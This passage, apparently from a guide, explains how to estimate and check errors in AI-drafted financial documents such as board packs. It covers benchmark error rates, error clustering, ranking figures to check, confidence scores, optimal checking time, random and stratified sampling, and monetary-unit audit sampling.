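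The gap between financial statements and shareholdings is more informative, because the models and the method were the same. A financial statement usually prints the meaning of a number beside it, while a fund manager's holdings report depends on rules printed elsewhere, such as which affiliated firms count towards a group total. On questions about such totals, between 52% and 58% of the claims were attached to the wrong thing. Some of these errors came from the test's search tool, which often missed passages the model needed. Zhu and colleagues' automatic scorer was also imperfect. A financial analyst who reviewed a sample put the overall share of correctly attached claims at 88.0%, compared with the scorer's 90.6%.

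Luo and colleagues' low error rates count only direct contradictions. Their software left another 5% to 11% of claims unverified, and it labelled the three Home Depot product-line figures "partially verified", so the misleading comparison with quarterly sales didn't count as an error. But when people reviewed 200 of the contradictions, they found that 12 were not clear contradictions. The true error rate is probably somewhat higher than 1.2% to 1.8%, but the study's data can't show how much higher.

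DualEntry's accounting benchmark has only 101 questions, including 13 on classifying transactions and 12 on the month-end close, according to its *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks*. A score of 92% on classification therefore means 12 correct answers out of 13, and 50% on the month-end close means 6 out of 12. With so few questions, small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.2% and Opus 4.7 scored 79.2%, a difference of one question. The newer Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 scored 75.3% and 72.3%, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026). The winner, a Grok model, missed about one task in six.

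The amount of context also matters. According to IT Brief New Zealand, DualEntry deliberately gave the models sparse transaction descriptions and incomplete memos. Digits, another vendor, reports that no general-purpose model passed 70% in its 2025 test on 17,792 real transactions. In Digits' 2026 test, the best general-purpose model reached 87% when it had extra context. A company that supplies its own account codes and past entries should expect fewer errors than one that pastes in only a bank statement.

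The best-known test of AI bookkeeping, now out of date, was run in 2025 by Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York. They had the leading models of the time close a software company's books month by month for a year. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of those calculated by human accountants. By the end of the year, according to Public Accountant, overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models recorded transactions before interpreting the source data correctly, then had trouble correcting them, and later entries built on the mistakes.

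Newer models handle single bookkeeping tasks much better than early ones. Chun, DualEntry's chief financial officer, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.2% on the tasks where GPT-4 scored 39.8%. But DualEntry tests each task separately, so its scores don't show whether a current model would still drift when closing the same books for twelve months.

### From one figure to a whole document

The 70% chance of at least one wrong figure in a board pack, given earlier for an AI that gets 99% of figures right, comes from a general formula. If a share p of figures is wrong and errors are independent, the chance that a document of n figures contains at least one error is:

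1 − (1 − p)^n

The board pack's 70% chance of at least one wrong figure combines a 36% chance of exactly one and a 34% chance of two or more. The average number of wrong figures is 1.2. At the 5% error rate in the earlier example, the chance of an error-free pack is only 0.2%. For a 95% chance of an error-free pack, the AI could get no more than about one figure in 2,300 wrong.

Luo and colleagues' memos roughly fit this formula for three of the four agents. Fewer than 2% of the claims were contradicted, but 37% to 41% of the memos, depending on the agent, contained at least one contradicted claim. If errors were independent, 43% to 47% of the three agents' memos would have contained one, not far from the 40% to 41% found. The fourth agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, averaged 63 claims per memo, with 1.77% contradicted. If its errors were independent, about 68% of its memos would have contained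 at least one, but only 37% did.

Codex's errors came in clusters. Codex memos with at least one contradicted claim had three on average, against about one and a half for the other agents, and 25 of its 360 memos had six or more. About a third of its errors, 132 of 402, were false statements that a company had not disclosed a figure. The Home Depot memo contains this error about comparable sales in three sections. The agent most likely missed the figure once and repeated the false statement each time the figure came up.

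### One wrong assumption, many wrong figures

Suppose the AI takes revenue for the board pack from the six-month column and uses $96m instead of the quarter's $50m. Every figure that depends on revenue is then wrong. Growth on the same quarter of last year appears to be 115% instead of 12%. With 400 employees, revenue per employee is $240,000 instead of $125,000. With receivables of $38.6m and 90 days in the quarter, customers appear to pay in 36 days instead of 69.

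Some results of the same mistake look normal. If the AI takes cost of sales from the six-month column too, at $58m instead of $30m, gross margin comes out at 39.6%, close to the correct 40%, because the two errors nearly cancel in the ratio. Agreement between figures is weak evidence here as well. Revenue is $96m in the summary, the table and the commentary because all three figures came from the same wrong column.

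Errors that share a cause can cluster in a few documents. Suppose 20 packs of 120 figures have an overall error rate of 1%, or 24 wrong figures. If the errors are independent, about 14 of the packs contain at least one. If a single wrong assumption in one pack caused all 24, the other 19 packs are free of errors, but a fifth of the figures in that pack are wrong, and the directors who receive it could misjudge the whole business.

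A wrong assumption about units affects every figure in a table. US fund managers reported the value of their holdings in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023, and in dollars from that date. An AI that applies the old rule to a newer report overstates every value a thousandfold but leaves the proportions between holdings correct.

An AI can also repeat the same misunderstanding across questions. Zhu and colleagues counted 172 "right number, wrong account" errors in questions about group shareholdings. In half of them, the AI gave one firm's holding as the group's total.

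Correcting one of these figures doesn't correct the others. In a sound spreadsheet model, changing the revenue input updates everything that depends on it, but in a written board pack the growth rate, revenue per employee and payment days stay as the AI wrote them. Asking the AI to make the correction may not be enough. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk describe a chatbot that acknowledged an error in a company's return on equity, stated the right figure and then kept using the wrong one.

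## Choosing which figures to recompute and how long to spend

The reviewer of the 120-figure board pack has time to trace 40 figures. If she starts on page one and stops after two hours, she checks whatever the AI happened to put first. She can do better by giving each figure a score:

score = probability of error × cost if it escapes × detection rate ÷ minutes to check

Errors are easiest to compare by the minutes needed to fix them later, including the time to reissue the pack and explain the correction to the directors. The score is then the number of minutes she can expect to save later for each minute of checking. She starts with the highest score and works down. In this invented example, the check always finds an error if there is one, so the detection rate is 100%.

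| Figure | Probability of error | Cost if it escapes | Time to check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin in the headline | 2% | 600 minutes | 3 minutes | 4 |
| Debt converted from euros | 10% | 300 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 |
| Headcount in a footnote | 5% | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 1 |

The debt figure is five times as likely to be wrong as the margin, but it ranks lower because it takes longer to check and an error in it would do less damage. Checking the headcount saves no time overall, since a minute of work saves a minute on average.

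The detection rate depends on how she checks. If she traces the margin to the AI's own worksheet, it and the score are both close to zero. With a detection rate of 50%, the margin scores 2 and drops below the debt.

Following the order can be a mistake near the end of the two hours. With ten minutes left, checking the margin and the headcount would save an expected 13 minutes. Spending all ten on the debt would save an expected 30, so the debt is the better choice even though its score is lower than the margin's.

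Without the cost term, this is the standard answer to an old search problem. An object is hidden in one of several boxes, each box takes a different time to search, and a search can miss the object. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, explains that the quickest strategy on average is always to search the box with the highest chance of success per minute. A search that finds nothing lowers the chance that the object is in that box. If the margin check has a 50% detection rate and finds nothing, a second look scores about 1, down from 2, assuming the two looks are independent. A reviewer who repeats the same check will probably miss the same error, so a second look should use another method.

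*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes a similar score for AI answers in general. It combines the chance that an answer is wrong, whether a reviewer can fix the error, the error's impact and the effort review takes. In the paper's benchmark, ranking by risk alone did almost as well as the full score on one measure when reviewers could look at 20% of the answers. The full score did better on another measure, but that result depends on assumptions about which kinds of error reviewers can fix.

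### Estimating the probability and the cost

The probabilities will always be rough. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), a test on financial spreadsheets, reports that the three best models of early 2026 got about 90% or more of simple lookups right, but just over 30% of complex calculations. Newer models have replaced these three, so the finding that lookups are more reliable than complex calculations is a better guide than the exact rates.

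Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, found the same ordering with four models. They made no errors extracting fields from fund documents, but only about 80% of their answers were right when they had to reconcile an opening balance with a closing one. One open model that scored 32% caused most of the shortfall, while the two closed models scored 97% and 99%. Because scores vary this much between models, a team's record of its own tool's past errors is more useful than an average across models.

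The cost of an error varies much more than its probability. For *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) audited 25 working spreadsheets from five organisations and confirmed 117 errors with the people who had built them. Correcting 47 of the errors changed nothing, often because the wrong cell held the same value as the right one. The largest error exceeded $100 million. People built all of these spreadsheets, but there is no obvious reason the cost of AI errors would vary less.

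Powell and colleagues also saw little connection between a spreadsheet's importance and its quality. One of the best spreadsheets they audited was for scheduling nurses and doctors, while some of the error-prone ones calculated tax liabilities in the billions. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that somebody has already taken more care over the important figures. Even a small error can be expensive in a debt figure close to a loan agreement's cap, so that figure belongs near the top of her list.

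A low score doesn't mean that a figure is right. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) points out that complex formulas are more likely to be wrong than ordinary ones, but there are probably tens of ordinary formulas for each complex one, so most of the errors are in the ordinary ones. Suppose the board pack has ten complex figures, each with a 10% chance of error, and 110 ordinary ones, each with a 2% chance. The reviewer can expect one error among the complex figures and 2.2 among the ordinary ones. If she checks all ten complex figures perfectly, about two-thirds of the expected errors remain.

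### Inputs that feed other figures

The time lost to a wrong input, such as revenue from the six-month column, includes the time lost to every figure that depends on it. Suppose revenue has a 2% chance of error and takes four minutes to check, and an error in revenue alone would waste 100 minutes. Its score is 0.5, so the check isn't worth the time. If eight other figures depend on revenue, and each would waste another 50 minutes, the total rises to 500 minutes and the score to 2.5.

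Checking the inputs also makes the figures calculated from them less urgent. If each input to a debt-to-earnings ratio has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the AI has a 1% chance of miscalculating the ratio, then the ratio has about a 5% chance of being wrong. Once the reviewer has traced both inputs and found them correct, that chance falls to 1%, so she should rescore the ratio before spending time on it.

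When a reviewer starts from a visibly wrong figure, *Spreadsheet Debugging* (2008) recommends tracing its formulas back to the faulty cell that influences it most, because correcting that cell may correct many others.

### When an AI's confidence score is useful

Some tools attach a confidence score to each figure, and experienced accountants step in more often when the score is low. The score could replace the reviewer's guess at the probability of error, but only if wrong figures score lower than right ones. Researchers often measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. That chance is 0.5 for a useless score and 1.0 for a perfect one.

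Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* at the Singapore bank OCBC, using two AI models to read invoices and advertising order forms. The models' stated confidence and their consistency when asked five times both scored poorly, at 0.54 to 0.74. Asking five times was no better than asking once, because the models often repeated the same wrong answer. One model mistook the print time for the issue date, with 94% confidence.

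The researchers combined the stated confidence with evidence from outside the model, such as whether the text was legible, whether the value appeared where similar documents print it, whether net plus tax equalled gross, and whether the other model gave the same value. The combined score reached 0.90 to 0.99. With a limit of 10% errors among the accepted fields, the researchers could use it to accept 49% to 72% of fields without human review, compared with 0.1% to 7.0% using the models' own signals. But a 10% limit is too loose for a board pack, since 60 accepted figures could include six wrong ones. With a 5% limit, they could accept only 28% of fields on real invoices using the combined score.

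Ahuja estimated how much AI output a person would have to review to leave no more than 1% of it wrong. Without a confidence score, the person had to review all of it. When the AI had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and the 1% limit held in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the AI also check its own work cut the share to 44%, but the limit held in only 16 set-ups. The 100% figure is partly a result of the method, because Ahuja's reviewer has only the AI's confidence to go on. A real reviewer can also rank by type of figure and by cost. When the models summarised real filings, their confidence scored 0.52, barely better than chance.

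A team might want a simple cut-off, such as accepting every figure that scores above 0.95. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, shows how easily this goes wrong, using 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from 800 receipts. When Gurram built the score and set the cut-off on the same fields, a target of 10% errors produced 12.7%. There were two other problems:

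- Errors cluster within documents, so the test data contained only about half as much information as the number of fields suggested.
- Many fields can share the same score, and a cut-off has to accept or reject them all together.

The software could accept only 6% of fields under the strictest guarantee, which treated each document as a single unit. Gurram's practical version accepted 32%, and people who checked a sample of those fields found only 1.3% wrong. The automatic marking had counted too many fields as wrong, so the real error rate at a cut-off can also be lower than the measured one.

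The confidence score must also apply to what is being checked. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) notes that high confidence in the characters doesn't mean the AI has debits and credits the right way round. Similarly, an AI can correctly read $96.0m with high confidence but take it from the wrong column.

A team can test its tool's scores against past packs that someone has checked in full, but it needs many packs, because 1,000 figures with a 2% error rate contain only about 20 wrong ones. Even a good score should move a figure down the ranking, not exempt it from checking. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026), written by an employee of a software vendor, reports 99.1% accuracy in the highest band of a combined score like the bank's. With the remaining 0.9% chance of error, the headline margin would still score 1.8 in the ranking, ahead of the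 footnote headcount.

### How long to keep checking

The ranking gives the reviewer an order but doesn't tell her when to stop. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, addresses this with a model based on naval search theory from the 1940s. The model concerns a whole draft, such as a one-page brief, and uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
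|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the draft contains a defect, such as a wrong figure | 5% |
| V | Minutes the reviewer spends checking | To be found |
| κ (kappa) | Average minutes it takes to find a defect that is there | 5 |
| R | Minutes it takes to repair a defect she has found | 10 |
| c | Minutes that an escaped defect costs later | 600 |
| q† | Chance of a defect below which checking doesn't pay | To be found |

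Here q is the share of drafts with a defect, which is higher than the share of wrong figures. If each figure has about a 0.6% chance of being wrong, a brief with nine figures has about a 5% chance of containing an error.

The chance of finding a defect within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). With κ at 5, that is 63% after five minutes and 86% after ten, so each further minute finds less than the one before. The expected total time, including later repairs, is:

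V + qR + q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)

One more minute of checking adds a minute to the first term and takes q(c − R)e^(−V/κ) ÷ κ off the last. The reviewer should continue as long as the saving is greater than one minute. At the very start, when V is zero, the saving is q(c − R)/κ. It exceeds one minute only if q is above the threshold:

q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is above the threshold, she should stop when the saving has fallen to exactly one minute. Solving for V gives:

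V = κ ln(q/q†)

In the example, q† is 5/590, or 0.85%. A draft with a 5% chance of a defect warrants about 9 minutes of checking (5 × ln(5.9)). This agrees with the ranking rule, because she stops when another minute of checking would score exactly 1.

### Why a better AI shortens the check

The same formula gives the best checking time for other values of q:

| Chance that the draft has a defect | Minutes of checking | Chance of finding the defect | Share of drafts that go out with a defect |
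|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

The reviewer stops checking when the chance that a defect is still in the draft has fallen to 0.85%. While q is above that threshold, a better AI means she starts closer to it and reaches it sooner, which saves her time but doesn't reduce escaped errors. Once q is below the threshold, she doesn't check at all, and any further improvement in the AI does reduce escaped errors.

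Quicker checks improve quality. If links to the source pages halve κ to 2.5 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.42%. The reviewer of the 5% draft then spends about 6 minutes instead of 9, and half as many drafts go out with a defect. Fewer errors also escape when each would do more damage, but that is because she checks for longer.

A κ of five minutes is reasonable for one page but too low for the whole board pack. If the reviewer traces 120 figures in random order at three minutes each, she needs about three hours on average to reach a single wrong one. With κ at 180 minutes and the other values unchanged, checking wouldn't be worthwhile unless the chance of a defect was above about 30%. Starting with the figures most likely to be wrong shortens the search and so lowers that threshold.

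### What over-trust costs

Suppose a draft has a 20% chance of a defect but the reviewer believes the chance is 2%. She checks for 4.3 minutes instead of 15.8, and 8.5% of such drafts go out with a defect instead of 0.85%. Including the repairs she no longer makes, she saves about 12 minutes per draft. The extra escaped errors cost about 46 minutes later, so the net loss is 33.5 minutes. For a reviewer who underestimates the chance of a defect by a factor of m but still does some checking, Lijo gives the loss as:

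κ(m − 1 − ln m)

Too much distrust wastes less time than too much trust. A reviewer who believes the chance of an error is ten times higher than it is loses a net 7 minutes to needless checking. Her lost time shows up immediately on her timesheet, whereas the time wasted by over-trust is lost later, often by someone else. So a manager who looks only at how fast reviews are finished will prefer the reviewer who trusts the AI too much.

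### Assumptions that break the result

The model assumes that a reviewer with enough time will find any defect. In practice, she may not notice that the AI used the wrong definition of debt, however long she looks. If she can recognise only half of all defects, then even under her best strategy 3.35% of the 5% drafts go out with a defect, compared with 1.85% of the 2% drafts. In that case a better AI does reduce escaped errors, contrary to the model's most striking result.

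The formulas also assume that the chance of finding a remaining defect is the same in every minute. Lijo tried two other patterns, one in which the chance rises over time and one in which it falls. The logarithmic formula failed, and the share of escaped errors changed with the quality of the AI. Over-trust made reviewers both faster and less accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons, and did not make them slower or more accurate in any.

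Several other assumptions are doubtful for a board pack:

- **One defect per draft.** A pack of 120 figures can easily contain several. A reviewer who stops at the first one leaves the rest, and even in the one-defect model stopping early changes the results slightly.
- **Sound repairs.** In a written pack, correcting revenue doesn't correct the growth rate.
- **No false alarms.** Real reviewers sometimes spend time investigating a figure that turns out to be right.
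- **A known error rate.** The reviewer needs to know q, and few finance teams have measured it.

The reviewer also needs to count all the time a wrong figure would take up later, including other people's. If it would take up 600 minutes across the company but she expects only 60 minutes of trouble for herself, her own threshold is 5/50, or 10%, and she won't check the 5% draft at all. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this conflict in a related model, where a worker can make a sensible decision for herself and still check less than her employer would want, without any bias or mistake about the AI. Small differences in how well people verify can lead some to check carefully and others not to check at all.

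Time is also worth more shortly before a deadline. *Queue & AI* (2026) assigns a value to scarce reviewer time, and as that value rises, reviewers check fewer outputs and spend less time on each. If a minute before the deadline is worth three ordinary minutes, the threshold in Lijo's formula triples to 2.5%, and the optimal time to spend checking the 5% draft falls from 8.9 minutes to 3.4.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

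Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers. Each checked a brief containing the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted the briefs from quarterly filings, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them, such as one from an earlier period or another company. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up the correct figures one line at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile only if the chance of an error was above 4.5%.

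In the over-trust test, 30% of the drafts had an error. When reviewers were told this rate, they let no errors through. When they were told it was 3%, they made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 9 of 40 briefs (22.5%) went out with a wrong figure. By the test's stated time values, they saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost an average of 135 minutes per brief to errors that got through.

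The errors escaped because reviewers didn't look up the lines that would have exposed them. Every reviewer that opened such a line corrected the figure. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped, since 17.5% of briefs still went out with a wrong figure. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the number unverified and then checked nothing.

When the reviewers were told the true error rate, they checked more as it rose, but in 96% of reviews they looked up either every line or none, rather than lengthening their checks gradually as the model predicts. At a 2% error rate, about three-quarters checked nothing, and from 10% upwards they all checked everything. A partial check would have been useful, because in a separate test one lookup found 32% of the planted errors and three found 48%.

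This is weak evidence about people, because the reviewers were all the same AI model and their instructions included the costs. Since 3% is below the 4.5% break-even rate, a reviewer that believed the 3% figure and did the arithmetic would rightly check nothing. The result shows how much damage a false error rate can do when a reviewer acts on it, but not how often finance staff would believe one. The planted errors may also have been easier to find than natural ones. Lijo prepared the preprint with substantial help from Claude, and someone else needs to replicate it.

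An earlier experiment on management consultants, which Lijo re-analyses, found a similar pattern in people. On a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants given GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time, compared with 38 minutes and 84.5% for those without it. Over-trust would explain this, but so would the consultants having little to lose from a wrong answer in an experiment.

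### The limit on time saved

Checking also limits how much time an AI can save. Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand. With the AI, a person spends P minutes writing the request, L minutes waiting and V minutes checking. The AI can speed up the work by at most a factor of H/(P + L + V), however accurate it is.

Lijo applies this to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review a draft, and GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to write one. Even if every draft had been perfect, the work would have been only 3.6 times faster. If the expert had redone every unsatisfactory draft from scratch, it would have been 1.12 times faster. OpenAI announced that AI could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster, but counted only the AI's own time.

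If the board pack takes 24 hours to prepare by hand and the AI drafts it almost instantly, a six-hour check makes the whole process at most four times faster. Cutting the check to two hours makes it up to 12 times faster, but only because 80 figures go to the directors untraced.

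## What a sample of checked figures can show

The 40 figures that the reviewer of the board pack traces can tell her something about the 80 she leaves alone, provided she picks them at random. People expect different things of a spot-check, often without separating them:

- finding out whether the draft contains any errors
- estimating how many it contains
- removing all of them

If the pack has several errors, checking a random sample of 40 figures will probably find at least one. The sample gives only a rough idea of how many errors there are, and correcting the ones it finds will almost never remove them all.

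Ranking figures by score works better than random sampling for removing expensive errors. But figures a reviewer chose because they looked risky are a poor guide to the rest. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), a guide to auditing federal bodies, says it is incorrect to project the results of such a selection to untested items.

### The chance of finding an error

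Suppose the reviewer numbers the figures from 1 to 120, has a spreadsheet draw 40 of them at random, and recognises every error she examines. If one figure in the pack is wrong, her chance of finding it is 40/120, or 33%.

If six are wrong, the chance that she misses all of them is:

80/120 × 79/119 × 78/118 × 77/117 × 76/116 × 75/115 = 8.2%

The first fraction is the chance that one wrong figure falls among the 80 she doesn't trace. If it does, 79 of the remaining 119 places are untraced, which gives the second fraction, and so on. She therefore finds at least one error with a probability of 92%. To find all six, every one of them has to fall among her 40:

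40/120 × 39/119 × 38/118 × 37/117 × 36/116 × 35/115 = 0.1%

Both results are cases of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If D figures in the pack are wrong, the chance that a sample of 40 contains exactly k of them is:

C(D, k) × C(120 − D, 40 − k) ÷ C(120, 40)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With D at 6, the formula gives:

| Wrong figures found | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
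|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8.2% | 26.3% | 33.8% | 22.2% | 7.9% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The formula holds even if the errors share a cause and appear together on one page, because she picks the figures at random. If she checks a page at a time instead, the formula no longer holds.

Some aims benefit from a larger sample much sooner than others. The last column of this table gives the largest number of wrong figures that could still be in the pack, at 95% confidence, if she finds none in her sample.

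| Figures traced | Time | Chance of finding a single wrong figure | Chance of finding at least one of six | Chance of finding all six | Errors still possible after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour | 17% | 67% | 0.001% | 15 |
| 40 | 2 hours | 33% | 92% | 0.1% | 7 |
| 60 | 3 hours | 50% | 99% | 1.4% | 4 |
| 80 | 4 hours | 67% | 99.9% | 8.2% | 2 |
| 100 | 5 hours | 83% | Over 99.9% | 33% | 1 |

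If a pack has six errors, three hours of checking will almost certainly find at least one. After five hours, she still has only a one in three chance of having found all six. If the pack has only one wrong figure, she would have to trace 114 of the 120 figures for a 95% chance of finding it.

These calculations assume that she recognises every wrong figure she examines. If she recognises only 70% of them, an illustrative rate (measured ones come later), her chances fall. If only one figure is wrong, her chance of catching it falls to 1/3 × 0.7, or 23%. If six are wrong, her chance of catching at least one falls from 92% to 80%.

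### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose she traces her random 40 figures and finds no errors. This would happen 5.3% of the time if seven figures in the pack were wrong, and 3.4% of the time if eight were. At the conventional 95% confidence level, she can rule out any number of errors that would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time, which means eight or more, but not seven. All seven would be among the 80 figures she didn't trace, so nearly 9% of those could be wrong.

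This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the pack has seven errors or fewer. To work out that chance, she would also need to know how often the AI makes errors in packs like this one.

A clean result is weaker evidence if she misses some of the errors in the figures she checks. At a 70% detection rate, there could still be ten wrong figures after a clean sample of 40, possibly including some she has already ticked. Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero.

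Even if she finds errors, she won't know exactly how many are in the pack. If two of the 40 figures are wrong, her best estimate is 5%, or six in the pack, but at 95% confidence the true number could be from 2 to 17. One pack is too small for a good estimate of an AI's error rate. If she checks 40 random figures from each of ten packs and finds 20 wrong in total, the estimate is still 5%, but the range narrows to about 3% to 8%. The range would be wider if the errors clustered in a few packs.

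### The rule of three

There is a quick way to interpret a clean sample from a large supply of figures or drafts. If a share p of them is wrong, the chance that n random ones are all right is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, rounded up. The approximation is good once n is above 30. For a reviewer who misses some errors, n should be multiplied by her detection rate, so 60 clean checks at a 70% detection rate count as 42.

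An example in the PCAOB's standard is consistent with this rule, although the standard never mentions it. When auditors test whether staff followed a control, such as approving each payment, they may accept a failure rate of up to 5%. According to the standard, 60 items with no failures can support that limit, while two or more failures suggest too high a risk that the true rate exceeds it. The standard doesn't address exactly one failure. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would have at most one failure 19% of the time, so one failure is also hard to accept.

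For the board pack, the rule gives 3/40, or 7.5%, which is nine figures out of 120. The exact answer of seven is lower because she has traced a third of the pack, while the rule assumes an unlimited supply of figures. *Missing data as data* makes the general point that a count of zero is stronger evidence when the sample covers nearly the whole population. With 100 clean figures out of 120, the rule would allow three errors in the pack, but the exact calculation only one.

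The result is an upper limit on the AI's error rate and shouldn't be reported as the rate itself. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that classifying the frequency of side effects by their upper limits can make effects that nobody observed look more common than they are.

### When clean drafts justify stopping the review

In Lijo's model of checking time, a one-page brief is worth checking only if the chance of a defect is above 0.85%. A team that wants to stop checking these briefs needs evidence that the AI's defect rate is below that threshold. That would take 352 checked drafts with no defects by the exact formula, or about 353 by the approximation of dividing 3 by 0.0085.

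If each brief has nine figures and each figure takes three minutes to trace, checking 352 briefs takes 158 hours. That sample is large enough only if the reviewer notices every defect. If she notices only 70% of them, she needs 504 clean briefs to support the same limit.

A good AI will often fail this test. If its true defect rate is 0.5%, low enough that checking isn't worthwhile, the chance of 352 clean drafts in a row is only 17%. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 70%. An AI with a single defect may still be below the threshold, but to show this the team would need about 560 drafts in total with no other defect. The team should also decide on its rule beforehand. If it plans for 352 drafts and extends the test to 560 whenever it finds one defect, the chance of wrongly passing an AI exactly at the threshold rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

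Lijo is right to limit the conclusion to "this kind of task". The clean drafts are evidence about one model, with one set of instructions, doing one job from one kind of source. Error rates vary so much between finance tasks that a clean record on one is weak evidence of accuracy on another.

A model update also restarts the count, because newer versions can be worse at a particular job, as in DualEntry's accounting tests. If the vendor changes the model after 300 clean drafts and the next 52 are also clean, only those 52 come from the new version. They put its defect rate below about 5.8%, compared with 0.85% for 352 clean drafts from one version. A team that produces 20 briefs a month needs almost 18 months to reach 352, and few models stay current for that long. Most teams can therefore use the threshold to decide how long to check, but they will rarely be able to prove that they can stop.

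The same thing can happen within one afternoon. If the reviewer finds an error and asks the AI to redraft the pack, the AI may change figures she has already traced. She should compare the two versions to see which figures changed. Otherwise, she has only checked figures in a draft that won't be sent.

### Sampling different kinds of figure separately

The pack from the earlier example has ten complex figures, each with a 10% chance of error, and 110 ordinary ones at 2%. A simple random sample of 40 would include only three or four of the complex figures. The reviewer can instead divide the pack into groups, which auditors call strata, and sample each one separately. If she checks all ten complex figures and a random 30 of the ordinary ones, she will find on average 1.6 of the 3.2 expected errors, compared with 1.1 from a simple random sample of 40. The gain is smaller if the complex figures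 take longer to check.

She has to keep the results separate too. Say she finds two errors among the ten complex figures and one among the 30 ordinary ones:

- Complex figures: she has checked them all, so the total is 2.
- Ordinary figures: 1 × 110/30 gives an estimate of 3.7.

The estimate for the pack is 5.7 errors, so about 2.7 remain after she corrects the three she found. If she had pooled the results, she would have estimated nine errors in the pack from the three in 40. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish regulator's text of the international sampling standard ISA 530, also allows auditors to project a result only to the stratum it came from, then add the projections together.

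Auditors often divide items into strata by amount. In IAASA's example, 20% of the items make up 90% of an account's value. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one whose error alone could exceed the tolerable misstatement. In a board pack, the headline figures and any ratio close to a loan agreement's limit belong in this group.

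The reviewer can also combine the ranking with a random sample. With time for 40 figures, she could check the 25 with the highest scores and a random 15 of the other 95. She would learn very little from the random checks in a single pack, since even if all 15 figures were correct, there could still be up to 15 errors among the 95. But if she did this for ten packs and all 150 random checks were clean, the error rate among low-scoring figures would be below about 2%. She could then use that rate instead of a guess in the next pack's ranking, as long as the model and the task haven't changed.

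### Monetary-unit sampling

In a ledger, every entry has an amount in the same currency, and large entries usually matter more than small ones. Auditors using monetary-unit sampling therefore draw individual dollars from the total and examine the entries that contain them, so an entry's chance of selection is proportional to its amount.

Suppose an AI has recorded a year's supplier invoices, totalling $60 million. The tolerable misstatement is $3 million and the auditor expects no errors. At 95% confidence, the number of selections is:

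3.0 × 60/3 = 60

The 3.0 comes from the rule of three. If $3 million of the $60 million shouldn't be there, 5% of the dollars are wrong, and the chance that 60 randomly chosen dollars are all correct is 0.95^60, or 4.6%.

The auditor divides $60 million by 60 to get an interval of $1 million. She picks a random starting point within the first million, say $370,000, and adds up the invoices in order. She selects the invoice that contains the 370,000th dollar, then the one with the 1,370,000th, and so on. Every invoice of $1 million or more is certain to be selected. One of $250,000 has a 25% chance, and one of $4,000 has a 0.4% chance. If there were 6,000 invoices and she drew 60 at random without regard to amount, each would have a 1% chance, including the largest. An invoice of more than $1 million can contain two of the selected dollars, so she may end up with fewer than 60 invoices.

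An auditor uses an error in the sample to estimate the total error in the interval it came from. If a $40,000 invoice should have been $30,000, 25% of it is wrong. She applies that 25% to the whole $1 million interval, which gives a projected misstatement of $250,000. If the invoice is at least as large as the interval, she counts only the actual error. GAO's manual gives an example of each case, using an interval of $300,000. A $50,000 error in a $500,000 item projects to $50,000, while a $100 error in a $1,000 item projects to $30,000.

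The auditor also has to allow for sampling risk. She chose 60 selections assuming no errors, so a clean sample puts the upper limit on misstatement at exactly $3 million. The $40,000 invoice raises that limit to about $3.4 million, which is more than she can tolerate, even though the projected misstatement is only $250,000. If she expects some errors, she needs a larger sample from the start.

### What monetary-unit sampling misses

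GAO recommends the method mainly for finding overstatements, when auditors know the amount of each item and expect little misstatement in total. Its own auditors use it when they expect errors in 10% of the sampled units or fewer, and a different method above 30%. Several of the errors that AI makes are a poor fit:

- **Omissions.** An invoice that the AI skipped has no dollars in the ledger, so the auditor can't select it.
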